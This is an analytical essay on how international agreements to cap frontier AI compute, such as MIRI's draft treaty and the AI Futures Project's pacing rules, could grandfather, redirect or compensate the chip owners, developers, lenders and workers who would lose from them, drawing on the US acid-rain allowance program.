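# Compensating or co-opting industry in international agreements to limit AI

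## Proposed limits on frontier AI and who would lose from them

A frontier AI limit is a binding cap or ban on developing AI systems more capable than existing ones. Some researchers and legislators want governments to adopt one by international agreement. They fear that companies will otherwise build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. An effective agreement would lower the value of existing chips, data centers, long-term computing contracts, and shares in the companies behind them. The firms, investors, lenders and workers whose income depends on the restricted activity are its vested interests, and they have the money and motive to lobby against a limit. A government that wants a limit has to decide what, if anything, to offer them.

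### Why the proposals count computing power

Today's AI models are very large sets of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer runs the model on huge amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. Developers then usually add a shorter round of post-training to shape how the model behaves. Inference means running the finished model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answer to a question.

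Training and running AI models both use AI chips (also called AI accelerators), specialized processors such as Nvidia's GPUs. A company barred from training large models would therefore still have working chips and customers who will pay to use them.

People measure compute (computing power) in operations or in hardware. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOPs it uses. Any stock of chips can be measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same total performance.

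A treaty could instead cap what models are able to do, but testing a model's capabilities requires a finished model, and by then the dangerous system may exist. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) limit compute because, they argue, nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear. Compute is also comparatively easy to find, since frontier training takes thousands of expensive chips and few companies can make them. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, Nvidia designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them, on machines that only the company ASML makes.

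Compute becomes a less accurate proxy for danger as algorithms improve, though. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. If that pace held for five years, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today. A cap on training that didn't restrict research would therefore allow increasingly capable models, which is why the MIRI draft restricts research as well.

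### The MIRI draft agreement

MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the draft in November 2025. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other states join later, and the two would govern it through an Executive Council that decides unanimously. A technical body would track chips, inspect sites and update the thresholds.

The training rules ban runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need monitoring, and approval from both US and Chinese inspectors. To get approval, the developer submits a report with its code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP. Smaller runs need no permission. MIRI's summary adds a separate ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP, to stop companies from extensively improving old models.

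Companies already train models above these limits. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and MIRI notes that by 2025 developers had trained roughly 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP. The draft would allow those models to stay in use but prohibit anyone from training similar ones. Scher and colleagues argue for a low limit because no one knows what scale is dangerous, and setting the limit too high would be a much worse mistake than setting it too low.

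A further rule would require anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place, about $500,000 worth in 2025, to move them into a monitored facility. Rough arithmetic shows why the threshold is set there. If each H100 does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of its rated peak in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, 16 of them would need 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and nearly five years to reach 10^24. A thousand would reach 10^24 in a month. Small owners outside the monitored sites could therefore break the reporting rule, but would struggle to break the ban.

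The research restrictions cover training methods that would significantly raise general capabilities or sharply cut the compute they need. They also cover training spread over many locations, more efficient AI chips, and ways of manufacturing them. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars stay legal, and existing chips stay in use under inspection. The halt could last for decades, and Scher and colleagues would lift it only after alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) had built a record of success. They acknowledge that the political will for these measures does not exist, and they propose working up to them in stages, beginning with transparency measures.

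### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, published a proposal called *AI 2040* in July 2026. Under the plan, the United States and China take control of AI chips, auditors check the data centers, and the two governments set a ceiling on capability that rises over time. The announcement describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, action by the two governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

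The two designs would affect chip owners very differently. Under the MIRI draft, a cluster built for frontier training may never do that work again within its useful life. Plan A's rising ceiling could allow more demanding work later, but an owner would still have to guess when the ceiling will move and whether chips bought today will be worth running by then. Plan A also assumes a great deal of growth. According to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on the announcement, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, even with severe negotiated limits on AI progress and robot production, and a "Citizen's Dividend" spreads the gains. Governments could then afford to pay off almost anyone, but that promise is worth less to a company that must repay its loans in 2029, before the growth arrives.

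Another reader objected that the scenario leaves out a government takeover of the AI companies, for which American law and history offer precedents. The objection is only a comment under a post, but it is relevant because the first dispute in a takeover would be over how much to pay the owners.

### Who would lose

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement "would impose costs on industry and financial markets." The list below of who would bear those costs is inferred from the draft's rules.

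- AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, would lose the right to train successors to their models. They could go on selling access to the present ones, but investors have paid largely for models that do not exist yet. Developers would also have to open their code and data to foreign inspectors for any medium-sized run, and some of what their researchers know would become illegal to pursue.
- Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, would keep their inference customers and lose the ones who rent thousands of chips for a large training run. They would pay to move clusters into monitored sites. If inspectors could not verify what the chips in a facility were doing, the facility would have to close.
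- For chipmakers the damage lies mostly in the future. Sales would need approval, demand for training chips would fall, and the research limits would block more efficient designs, which are the main reason customers replace hardware that still works. TSMC and ASML would share in this loss.
- Data center builders have land, half-finished halls and orders for electrical equipment. A building designed around frontier training may suit inference well enough, or it may be too large and in the wrong place.
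- Lenders would see their collateral shrink while the borrower's income fell. A bank does not share in the profits if AI succeeds, so it has little reason to sit through the uncertainty.
- Shareholders come last in line when a company cannot pay everyone, and they take the loss as soon as the market expects a limit, well before one takes effect.

Workers would lose too. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research, but many more build and supply the data centers. A single company can also fall into several of the affected groups. Google, for example, designs chips, rents them out, builds data centers and trains models.

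Some owners might even gain from limits. If states slowed the production of new chips while demand for inference kept growing, chips already installed would become scarcer and more expensive. A developer with one of the best permitted models could stop spending on the next one without fearing that a rival would overtake it. Companies therefore might not respond to a limit as a bloc, since a rule that enriched the owners of full data centers could also ruin a builder whose site was still empty.

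### Five terms, and a town that bans wood stoves

Suppose a town bans wood-burning stoves because of the smoke. If households can keep stoves they installed before January 1, the town is grandfathering, or exempting what already exists from the new rule, and January 1 is the cutoff date. A family that bought a stove last winter, expected to use it for twenty years and now has to switch it off owns a stranded asset, one that loses its value before the end of its expected life because rules or markets have changed. Compensation is the town paying the family the price of the stove. If the text of the rule lets pizzerias keep burning wood, that use has an exemption, or carve-out. A transition fund is a pool of money the town sets up to retrain chimney sweeps and help households buy heat pumps.

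The tools can be combined, but they can also work against one another. A town that lets people keep using all their old stoves spends nothing on compensation, and its air gets cleaner only slowly.

### Where politics stands at the end of November 2026

Washington and Beijing have agreed to talk about AI but not to cap it. In September 2026, President Trump gathered technology executives at the White House to sign a voluntary accord, which deals mainly with self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. The same month, the US and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue," due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that through the dialogue the two sides would compare ways of testing models before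 release and of keeping humans in command, and would open a direct channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed that humans should take part in any military decision that uses AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centers. Those controls are meant to preserve an American lead, whereas the MIRI draft would require each country to admit the other's inspectors. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes any global regulation that could restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine's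 *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Four days later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states for a multilateral framework with independent oversight by next year. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Bills in the US and the UK would go further (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). The American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until Congress passes comprehensive rules (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but Stanton (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, 2026) expects the White House to be unreceptive. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario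 Amodei, and OpenAI each proposed conditions on further development, but neither proposed a halt (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026; Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026).

Voters have also turned against data centers. In the US midterm elections of November 3, they chose tighter control in 46 of the 47 local data center ballot measures decided by the next day, according to Ballotpedia's count (Greenwood, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, 2026). Of the 34 newly elected governors, 12 (35 percent) support bans or moratoriums, according to Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026). Since the vote, Edmond, Oklahoma, has extended its moratorium to June 2027. Democrats in Congress have proposed keeping data centers off public land, and New York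 legislators are considering the first statewide ban (American Journal News, *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion*, 2026).

Local opposition to data centers is about water, noise and electricity bills, and a moratorium on new buildings would not limit frontier AI, because a company could still train whatever it likes in existing ones or build in the next state. The opposition may also be widespread without being strong. In an AP poll reported in KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*, about three-quarters of voters opposed a new data center in their community, but only about a quarter called the issue crucial to their vote for Congress. Still, local opposition threatens some of the same owners that a frontier AI limit would. It disrupted at least 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to a Data Center Watch figure cited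 in *OpenAI promises greater transparency in data centre deals after backlash* (Bass, 2026).

OpenAI responded two days after the vote with a "National Community Compact," announced in *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*. It promised to pay the full cost of its electricity and the supporting infrastructure, to publish its water and power use, and to sign no nondisclosure agreements with public officials. The Indian Express' *OpenAI pledges to pay electricity, infrastructure costs for future AI data centres* points out that the promises cover only future campuses that OpenAI owns and operates. This is the reverse of compensation, since the company pays its neighbors. To deal with stranded assets, OpenAI would also provide financial assurances before major spending begins, so that other electricity customers do not pay if a campus is delayed or cancelled.

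### Five positions on the owners

A government that wanted a frontier AI limit could treat the people who stand to lose from it in five ways.

- Let existing hardware stay in use, so that the limit falls on new training or new chips and owners keep what they had before the cutoff date.
- Redirect the hardware: owners go on running their chips, but only for permitted work such as inference or scientific computing.
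- Pay owners for what they lose when they close a facility or give up their chips.
- Fund the transition internationally, with states pooling money for the extra cost of complying and with rules that let producers profit from permitted substitutes.
- Impose the limit without payment, and treat the loss as a risk that investors in a dangerous technology took on themselves.

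## Letting existing hardware stay in use

Of the five positions, grandfathering costs the government the least. Owners keep running the chips they have, so the government doesn't have to compensate them or decide what used chips are worth. Grandfathering is also arguably fairer, because a company that bought chips in 2025 broke no rule, and changing the rules afterwards would punish it for investing in good faith.

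The political argument for letting existing hardware stay in use is that it gives owners a reason to want the agreement to last. Owners who can still run their chips while rivals struggle to add new ones benefit from the agreement and have a reason to report competitors who cheat, whereas owners whose chips have been switched off would gain if it collapsed. States have a similar reason to support the agreement. Under the MIRI draft, only parties may own or operate AI chips in quantity, and Scher and colleagues count that permission as an incentive to join.

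Grandfathering protects only what already exists, though, so it does little for chipmakers and AI developers, whose losses lie mostly in the future.

### What owners keep under the MIRI draft

A data center with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay in place and privately owned if inspectors can fit it with monitoring equipment and secure it against theft. Clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move into a manageable number of shared facilities, where their owners would use them remotely. Cloud customers already use hardware this way, and Scher and colleagues don't think the requirement is especially burdensome.

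The 16 H100-equivalent rule would apply from early on. Governments would have 120 days to find, list and move every cluster above that size, although a timetable in the appendix allows until the second year to register the smallest ones. From then on, nobody could move a chip without 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, and its owner couldn't sell the parts without permission. Owners would keep their property but have much less freedom to move or sell it.

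How safe the remaining rights are depends on who can change the rules. In the MIRI draft, the United States and China can each veto any lasting change, so an American owner needs to persuade only one government to block a tighter limit. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft, has the same 16-chip rule and 120-day period but puts a 15-member council in charge. The council decides most questions by majority, so other countries could outvote the owner's government.

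Article V, which covers chip consolidation, does not promise owners any compensation in either its binding text or its notes. The notes do mention the Takings Clause of the US Constitution as one legal route to centralizing chips in the United States. That clause allows the government to seize private property for public purposes if it pays for it. A later appendix says governments "may offer compensation" to people who bring their chips in early. Governments could buy the chips outright, subsidize the owner's electricity, or pay a reduced price for broken chips so that nobody repairs them in secret.

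Those payments serve the narrow purpose of uncovering small hidden clusters. Scher and colleagues rate them as very useful for rounding up domestic clusters of 16 to 100 chips and somewhat useful for clusters of 1,000, but give no rating for clusters of 10,000 or more. Big data centers are easy to find, so there is no need to pay anyone to reveal them. A large owner whose chips lost half their value under the agreement would therefore have no claim to the payments.

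### The cost of leaving the chips in place

An agreement could also require the chips to be destroyed. Scher and colleagues considered this but decided against it, because the chips do useful work and because they think inspectors can track the chips and check what they are used for. They also wanted a plan with some chance of adoption.

The agreement's proponents concede that letting existing hardware stay in use shortens the breakout time, which is how long a country that abandons the agreement would need to build superintelligence. If the world had dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild, and other countries would have plenty of time to intervene. If existing chips stayed in use, a defector could start at once. According to the proponents' table, which assumes 8-bit arithmetic rather than the slower 16-bit kind, 10,000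 H100-equivalents would reach the banned threshold of 10^24 FLOP in a little over a day, and 100,000 would reach it in under three hours. Crossing the threshold is not the same as building superintelligence, but these figures show how quickly a defector could complete a forbidden training run.

The draft partly protects against this by requiring a state to give 12 months' notice before leaving and to hand over or disable its chips during that time. Scher and colleagues also describe a stronger option that they left out of the draft, in which American and Chinese officials install switches that let each side permanently shut down the other's clusters. Either measure would make an owner's rights depend on its government's conduct. A bank lending against a data center in Virginia would have to consider whether the United States might leave the agreement and, if the switches were installed, whether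 China might use them.

Whether to let owners keep their existing chips therefore depends on confidence in inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) found that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centers, counting chips and installing cameras, but that most of the other methods it surveyed need years of research. If an agreement came soon, letting owners keep their chips would mean having foreign inspectors on site for a long time.

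### What the right attaches to

A rule that existing hardware may stay in use leaves many choices open. No published AI proposal covers them in detail, so the choices below are inferred from the logic of such rules.

If the right to keep operating is attached to a chip, it ends when the chip fails. AI chips typically last only a few years, so the right expires on its own, but owners have a reason to keep old chips running longer. A right attached to a site lets the owner replace worn-out chips, which protects the builder and the bank that financed the building. If the site's right is for 100 megawatts of electricity, each new generation of more efficient chips will do more computation within that limit, whereas a right to 50,000 H100-equivalents fixes the amount of computing power.

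Giving the right to keep using existing chips to their owner suits companies that rent space in other people's data centers. The agreement could instead give each country a total allowance and let its government divide it among companies, so negotiators would not have to argue over individual companies. But the dispute between countries over their shares would be worse. If each share is based on the chips a country holds today, the agreement makes the current leader's advantage permanent, and the other side has little reason to sign.

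The MIRI draft borrows from several of these. It calls for registering individual chips, declaring sites, and reserving both for countries that join. It sets no fixed quota for any owner. The council may limit annual global chip production to replacements and "modest expansion," but the draft doesn't specify which companies would get the new chips.

Negotiators would also have to decide whether owners can sell their rights. Trading lets the chips run where they are most valuable and gives owners who want to leave the business some money, but it could also concentrate computing power in a few companies. The MIRI draft would normally allow chip sales between member countries, with tracking.

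### Two firms and three baselines

If an agreement lets every existing chip keep running, it doesn't need to allocate permission to run them. The baseline for allocation matters only if the limit is lower than the existing stock.

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each own 60,000 H100-equivalents on the cutoff date. Alder has had its chips for three years, while Birch bought its chips in the past year. Alder's chips are busy 40 percent of the time and Birch's 80 percent. The government will let 90,000 of the 120,000 chips run, so it gives out 90,000 free allowances, each covering one chip and worth $5,000 a year.

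| Baseline | Alder's allowances | Birch's allowances |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned on the cutoff date | 45,000 | 45,000 |
| Average number owned over three years | 67,500 | 22,500 |
| Computation done in the past year | 30,000 | 60,000 |

Alder has 37,500 fewer allowances in the third row than in the second, a loss worth $187.5 million a year, although nobody has bought, sold or moved a chip. Both companies would hire lobbyists to influence the wording of that clause.

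Under the three-year average, Alder gets 7,500 more allowances than it has chips. If it can sell them, Birch will buy them, and 90,000 chips will run as planned. Otherwise, they will go unused and only 82,500 chips will run. As long as trading works smoothly, the baseline mostly affects who gets the money and has little effect on how much computing is done.

The choice of baseline also affects how companies behave. Counting chips on a future cutoff date encourages companies to buy more before then, a problem covered in a later section. Counting computation encourages them to run pointless computations. An average over past years is harder to manipulate, but it disadvantages recent entrants like Birch, which may also have the largest debts.

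### How free allowances helped pass the acid rain law

The United States tried two forms of grandfathering on its power plants, with very different results. The first, under clean air laws of 1970 and 1977, held new plants to strict national standards but left most old ones lightly controlled, so utilities kept the old plants open for longer. By 1985, units that did not meet the 1971 standard for new plants produced 83 percent of the industry's sulfur dioxide, according to Joskow and Schmalensee (1998), in *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy*. Sulfur dioxide from plants that burned high-sulfur coal, many of them in the Midwest, was falling as acid rain on the Northeast and Canada.

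In 1990 Congress switched to a cap. From 2000, power plants could together emit about 9 million tons a year, and a utility needed an allowance for every ton. The government gave away nearly all the allowances, which utilities could trade or save. People at the time expected the allowances to be worth about $5 billion a year. The basic formula for allocating them used each generating unit's fuel consumption from 1985 to 1987, years that were over before the bill was written, so no company could raise its share by burning more coal.

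Congress then made exceptions, writing about 30 separate allocation rules for the second phase of the program. One helped a few units in North Dakota, the home state of the senator who chaired the environment committee. Others gave extra allowances to ten "dirty" Midwestern states and to a group of "clean" states, which Joskow and Schmalensee describe as efforts to "buy off" two well-organized blocs. In the first phase, two Wisconsin units received allowances even though they had shut down in 1988.

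All this bargaining did little harm to the cap because of a provision known as the ratchet. However many allowances the special rules granted, the government would scale down nearly everyone's second-phase allowances to fit a fixed total. A favor to Florida therefore came mostly out of other utilities' shares. The ratchet cut allowances by 9.6 percent, when most of the people involved had expected less than 5. A late first-phase bonus for Illinois, Indiana and Ohio was not limited in this way. An AI agreement could copy the ratchet by fixing the total amount of computing before governments and companies argue over their shares.

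It is harder to say how many votes the allowances won. Congress never voted on the allocation separately. Joskow and Schmalensee simulated such votes and found that the actual allocation would probably have beaten plausible alternatives, which suggests that it suited the Congress of the day but not that the law would have failed without it. Other things had changed as well. President Bush had replaced Reagan, who opposed the controls, and a supporter from Maine had taken over as Senate majority leader from a West Virginian who had blocked them. The high-sulfur coal states, which had the most to lose, failed to stop the law and got fewer allowances than several neutral formulas would have given them. (Schmalensee helped prepare the Bush administration's proposal, so he had inside knowledge and also a stake in how the program looked.)

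*The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) concludes that the program performed well but credits a substantial part of its low cost to earlier railroad deregulation.

Coal miners did much worse than utilities. An amendment that would have given generous aid to miners who lost their jobs failed in the Senate by one vote. The final law authorized $250 million for displaced workers of all kinds, but the government had spent less than $29 million of it by May 1995. Free allowances go to the plant's owner, and the right to keep using existing chips would likewise go to the chips' owner, so it would not compensate a data center technician who lost her job.

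Congress also stated that allowances were not property, so it could later cut or cancel them without paying. An AI agreement would need the same clause for governments to tighten its limits without buying back rights they had given away, though hardware owners would prefer those rights to count as property.

### How large the free share has to be

Giving companies all the allowances can leave them richer than they were before the limit. In *Neutralizing the Adverse Industry Impacts of CO2 Abatement Policies*, Bovenberg and Goulder (2000) simulated limits on carbon dioxide in a model of the US economy with 13 industries. They found that the government could protect the profits of coal, oil and gas producers by giving away only a small percentage of the allowances and selling the rest. Giving away all the allowances would bring those companies gains many times larger than their losses.

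A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose coal companies sell 100 tons at a margin of $1 a ton, for a profit of $100. The government caps sales at 90 tons and auctions a permit for each ton. The scarcity raises the price of coal by $2.50 a ton. A permit costs $3, so the companies absorb the other 50 cents. They now earn 50 cents a ton on 90 tons, or $45, which is $55 less than before. But the permits are worth $270 in total, so the government could make up the loss by giving the companies about a fifth of them for free. If it gave them all the permits, they would earn $315, more than three times their original profit.

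The result depends on customers paying more, and that may not happen with AI. A limit on the number of chips would work much like the coal cap. It could raise rents, and owners might then need little or no further help. A ban on large training runs could instead lower rents, because the owners of chips now used for training would all look for inference customers at once. Permission to run a chip would then be worth less, and even a 100 percent free allocation might not cover the loss.

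The MIRI draft bans the training and also allows the council to limit chip production, so rents could rise or fall. A government could reasonably wait to see which happens before promising owners anything more. Bovenberg and Goulder's model is also limited because it assumes that workers move between industries without cost, so its small percentage covers only shareholders.

### Better algorithms on the same chips

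A fixed stock of chips becomes more capable as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 study's figure of a threefold gain each year. At that rate, the gain would be 27-fold after three years, so a cluster of 10,000 chips could then train a model that would take 270,000 chips today.

Progress could also be faster. The same study estimates that the transformer architecture behind today's language models cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. If one more advance of that size came on top of the usual trend, the three-year gain would be about 194-fold. Scher and colleagues warn that AI systems able to automate AI research could speed up progress further. At an assumed pace of tenfold a year, the three-year gain would be 1,000-fold.

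The unmonitored clusters would become a problem first. According to the paper's table, 16 H100s need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. After three years of threefold annual progress, they could need only 27 days to match the capability that takes 10^24 FLOP today. With the extra advance they would need about four days, and at the tenfold pace less than one. To keep the 16-chip rule as strict as it was at the start, even at the threefold pace, inspectors would have to lower the threshold to about 0.6 of an H100, and everyone who owned a single H100 would need to register.

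One response is to shrink the allowances as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, an owner who may run 100 chips in the first year may run 33 in the second, 11 in the third and 4 in the fourth. Over the four years, the owner gets 148 chip-years of use, 63 percent less than the 400 under a fixed allowance. The financial loss would be smaller, because the remaining chips would earn higher rents and better algorithms might let each one serve more customers. The owner would still lose much of what grandfathering was supposed to protect, and would probably ask to be paid for it.

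The MIRI draft lets existing chips stay in use and tries to stop the research that makes them more capable. If it stopped that research completely, a fixed right to use the chips would be safe indefinitely. If it only slowed progress to a factor of 1.5 a year, the capability of a fixed stock of chips would grow by a factor of 3.4 over three years, and an owner whose allowance shrank to match would lose 40 percent of its chip-years over four years. Owners of existing chips therefore have a financial interest in strict research limits, even though the same companies often employ the researchers.

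A schedule for shrinking allowances would have to be either announced in advance or adjusted as progress is measured. Lenders would prefer an announced schedule, because they could work out what a data center will earn. An adjustable one is safer, and the MIRI draft already provides for some adjustment. Its technical body would test newly trained models and could change the training thresholds and the 16-chip rule with immediate effect for 30 days. A compromise would be to guarantee owners a minimum number of chips each year and let inspectors decide on anything above it. Banks would then lend against the minimum, which would have to be low enough to be safe even if the research limits failed.

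## Turning clusters over to inference and science

If an owner's allowance shrinks every year, some working chips must sit idle. Redirecting clusters to inference and science keeps every chip running and limits only what the chips may be used for. A developer stops training larger models but can use the same cluster to serve customers or rent it to a weather service, so owners still earn money and the public keeps the AI it already has.

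Turning clusters over to inference works best if people want far more of today's AI than they can get. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says in Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win* that the world will not have enough compute to satisfy demand. He estimates that 10 to 20 million people use AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), compared with about a billion who use ChatGPT. Brockman has an interest in predicting high demand, since OpenAI raised $122 billion this year and will spend much of it on computing infrastructure. But Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who wants to slow AI down, makes a similar claim. Interviewed by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he argues that AI frozen at today's level would still transform the economy over 20 years about as much as the internet did. A columnist at Semafor expects years of growth from current models if companies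 build more data centers.

These are all forecasts, and some of the demand Brockman describes is probably for models that don't exist yet. A firm that would pay for an agent that can finish a week's work may not want one that gets stuck after a day.

Redirecting clusters also helps chip owners more than model developers. If nobody may train a better model, rivals catch up with the leader and then compete on price. Kokotajlo expects this under Plan A, where several companies in several countries reach the permitted ceiling and AI becomes a commodity. That is good for customers and for a company that rents chips to all the competitors, but bad for a developer whose investors paid for a lead.

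### The AI Futures Project's allocation rules

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to "pace" automated AI development. About a week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed rules for how companies may divide their computing power. The rules cover only the United States, but the group recommends broadly similar ones for an international agreement.

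The first rule is a stopgap that would require companies to use all their compute for external inference and leave any chip without a paying customer idle. The group thinks the US government could impose it with little preparation. Frontier training would stop, but the group acknowledges that companies could stockpile data beforehand for later training and that their engineers could keep making inference more efficient. Two governments that didn't trust each other would find the rule harder to adopt quickly, and without preparation each might have to switch off most of its chips for a while.

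The second rule would let some research resume. A company would have to use at least 70 percent of its compute for external inference and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 percent for making models more capable. A developer with a million H100-equivalents might now use 400,000 to serve customers and 600,000 to improve its models. Under the stopgap, all one million would serve customers. Under the second rule, 700,000 would serve customers, 250,000 would do safety research, and 50,000 would be left for improving models.

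The publication requirement exists because regulators can't easily tell safety research from capability research. Most projects contain some of each, and the company knows far more about them than the government does. So auditors would check only that the company had published its results and code. A company that used this share to improve its models would bear the whole cost and hand the benefits to its competitors.

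Requiring companies to publish everything also has a drawback, because they will keep their best code out of the safety experiments, which will then reveal less about their real models. The group would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as anything that reveals a model's architecture, and would start the safety share at about 5 percent while everyone learns how the rule works. Companies could also meet the requirement by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. The blogger thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, likes the idea of a safety minimum but sees obvious problems in defining what counts.

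Owners would earn nothing from the quarter of their fleet set aside for safety work, and rivals would get the results for free. Kokotajlo has also suggested a simpler split of 80 percent for customers and 20 percent for research and development. This would leave more of the fleet earning revenue but allow up to four times as much capability work as the 5 percent rule.

Both versions apply to the developer, which often doesn't own the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts the compute each frontier developer uses separately from what it owns, because some developers rent most of theirs. A developer with too few customers to fill 70 percent of its fleet could comply by returning rented chips until its customers filled 70 percent of the rest. The cloud company would then have to find someone else to rent the returned chips.

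### How much the minimums would slow development

The group ran the second rule through its own forecasting model. It assumed that the minimums begin once companies reach "Automated Coder," the point at which AI can fully automate software engineering, and that companies spend the remaining 5 percent on capability research. It also assumed that published safety research helps capabilities as much as spending another 5 percent on capability research would. It used the median estimates of two of its forecasters for the pace without a rule.

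According to the group, a constant percentage gains most of its extra time while AI is still relatively weak. Extra time would be more valuable later, when the danger is greater and more capable AIs could do more useful safety research. The group therefore compares the minimums with a third option, which would let companies use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. That rule would slow progress less at first and more later.

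According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the AI Futures Project separately estimates that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, about five times faster. That implies speed rises with compute to the power of about 0.7. Cutting capability research from 60 percent of the fleet to an effective 10 percent is a sixfold cut, which would make the explosion about 3.5 times slower (6^0.7 ≈ 3.5). The table repeats the calculation for other starting points. This is a back-of-the-envelope inference, and the group's full model includes much more.

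| Share of compute on capability research before the rule | Slowdown if safety research adds the equivalent of 5 percent | Slowdown if it adds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 2.6 times | 4.3 times |
| 60 percent | 3.5 times | 5.7 times |
| 80 percent | 4.3 times | 6.9 times |

In one of the group's examples, full-speed development takes 18 months to get from Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At 3.5 times slower, it would take a little over five years. The gap between the last two columns shows how much the slowdown depends on what leaks out of the safety research.

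The calculation assumes a fleet of fixed size, and the rule looks weakest to me as a way of limiting AI over many years because fleets can grow. If a company's fleet grows tenfold, 5 percent of it is half of the original fleet. If spillover from safety research adds the same amount again, capability work has as much compute as the whole fleet had at the start. Redirecting compute to inference makes this growth more likely, since inference revenue pays for new chips. The group would have the government measure capabilities regularly and raise the minimums if progress was too fast. A treaty could instead cap research compute at a fixed number of chips.

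A country acting alone also has a time limit. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the lead at six to seven months, or 13 to 14 if Chinese companies couldn't learn from American ones. It concludes that the United States would lose a chunk of its lead by restricting compute, but probably not all of it. So one country could probably keep its clusters on inference for a year or so, whereas an international agreement might keep them there for decades.

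### Moving resources only after a threshold

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, proposes that the government first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to cause severe risks and set a threshold for each. The government would step in only after a company crossed a threshold. It would then give the company incentives to move computing power and staff out of that research and into inference and new applications, or into making AI safer and society better able to withstand it.

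The institute gives a few examples of a threshold, which it says are not actual proposals. One is an AI system finding an efficient way to break a widely used form of encryption. Another is a series of incidents in which misaligned AI causes more than a set amount of harm.

The rule is attractive because people can agree on a threshold while disagreeing about the future. Someone who doubts that AI will soon automate its own development expects the rule never to apply, and so gives up little by accepting it. It would also disturb owners less, because they could use their clusters for anything until the threshold was crossed. The think tank's own staff are cautious even about this. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues write that they aren't certain the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides.

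The proposal is vaguest about incentives. The institute wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that evaluates frontier models, to write guidelines in advance, including plans for reallocating researchers and compute and for preserving "the commercial viability of AI companies." CAISI could also sign contracts with the companies, for example to subsidize compute for their alignment teams. The institute recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI and says managing a real response would take substantially more.

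If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, $84 million pays for about 4,800 of them for a year and leaves CAISI nothing for staff. A subsidy of that size might help an alignment team, but it would take far more to persuade a company to give up several hundred thousand chips' worth of research that it thinks will decide who wins the market. The AI Futures Project lists taxes among the other ways to shift compute. A tax on restricted research could be much larger than the subsidy without costing the government anything, but companies would fight it because they would be the ones paying.

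Waiting is also risky. The AI Futures Project points out that a government that plans to act later may change its mind, or may still be arguing about whether AI has reached the milestone when AI passes a more dangerous one. Lenders would have a smaller version of this problem, because a loan against a research cluster would depend on when AI reached a threshold, which nobody could predict.

### What science could do with the chips

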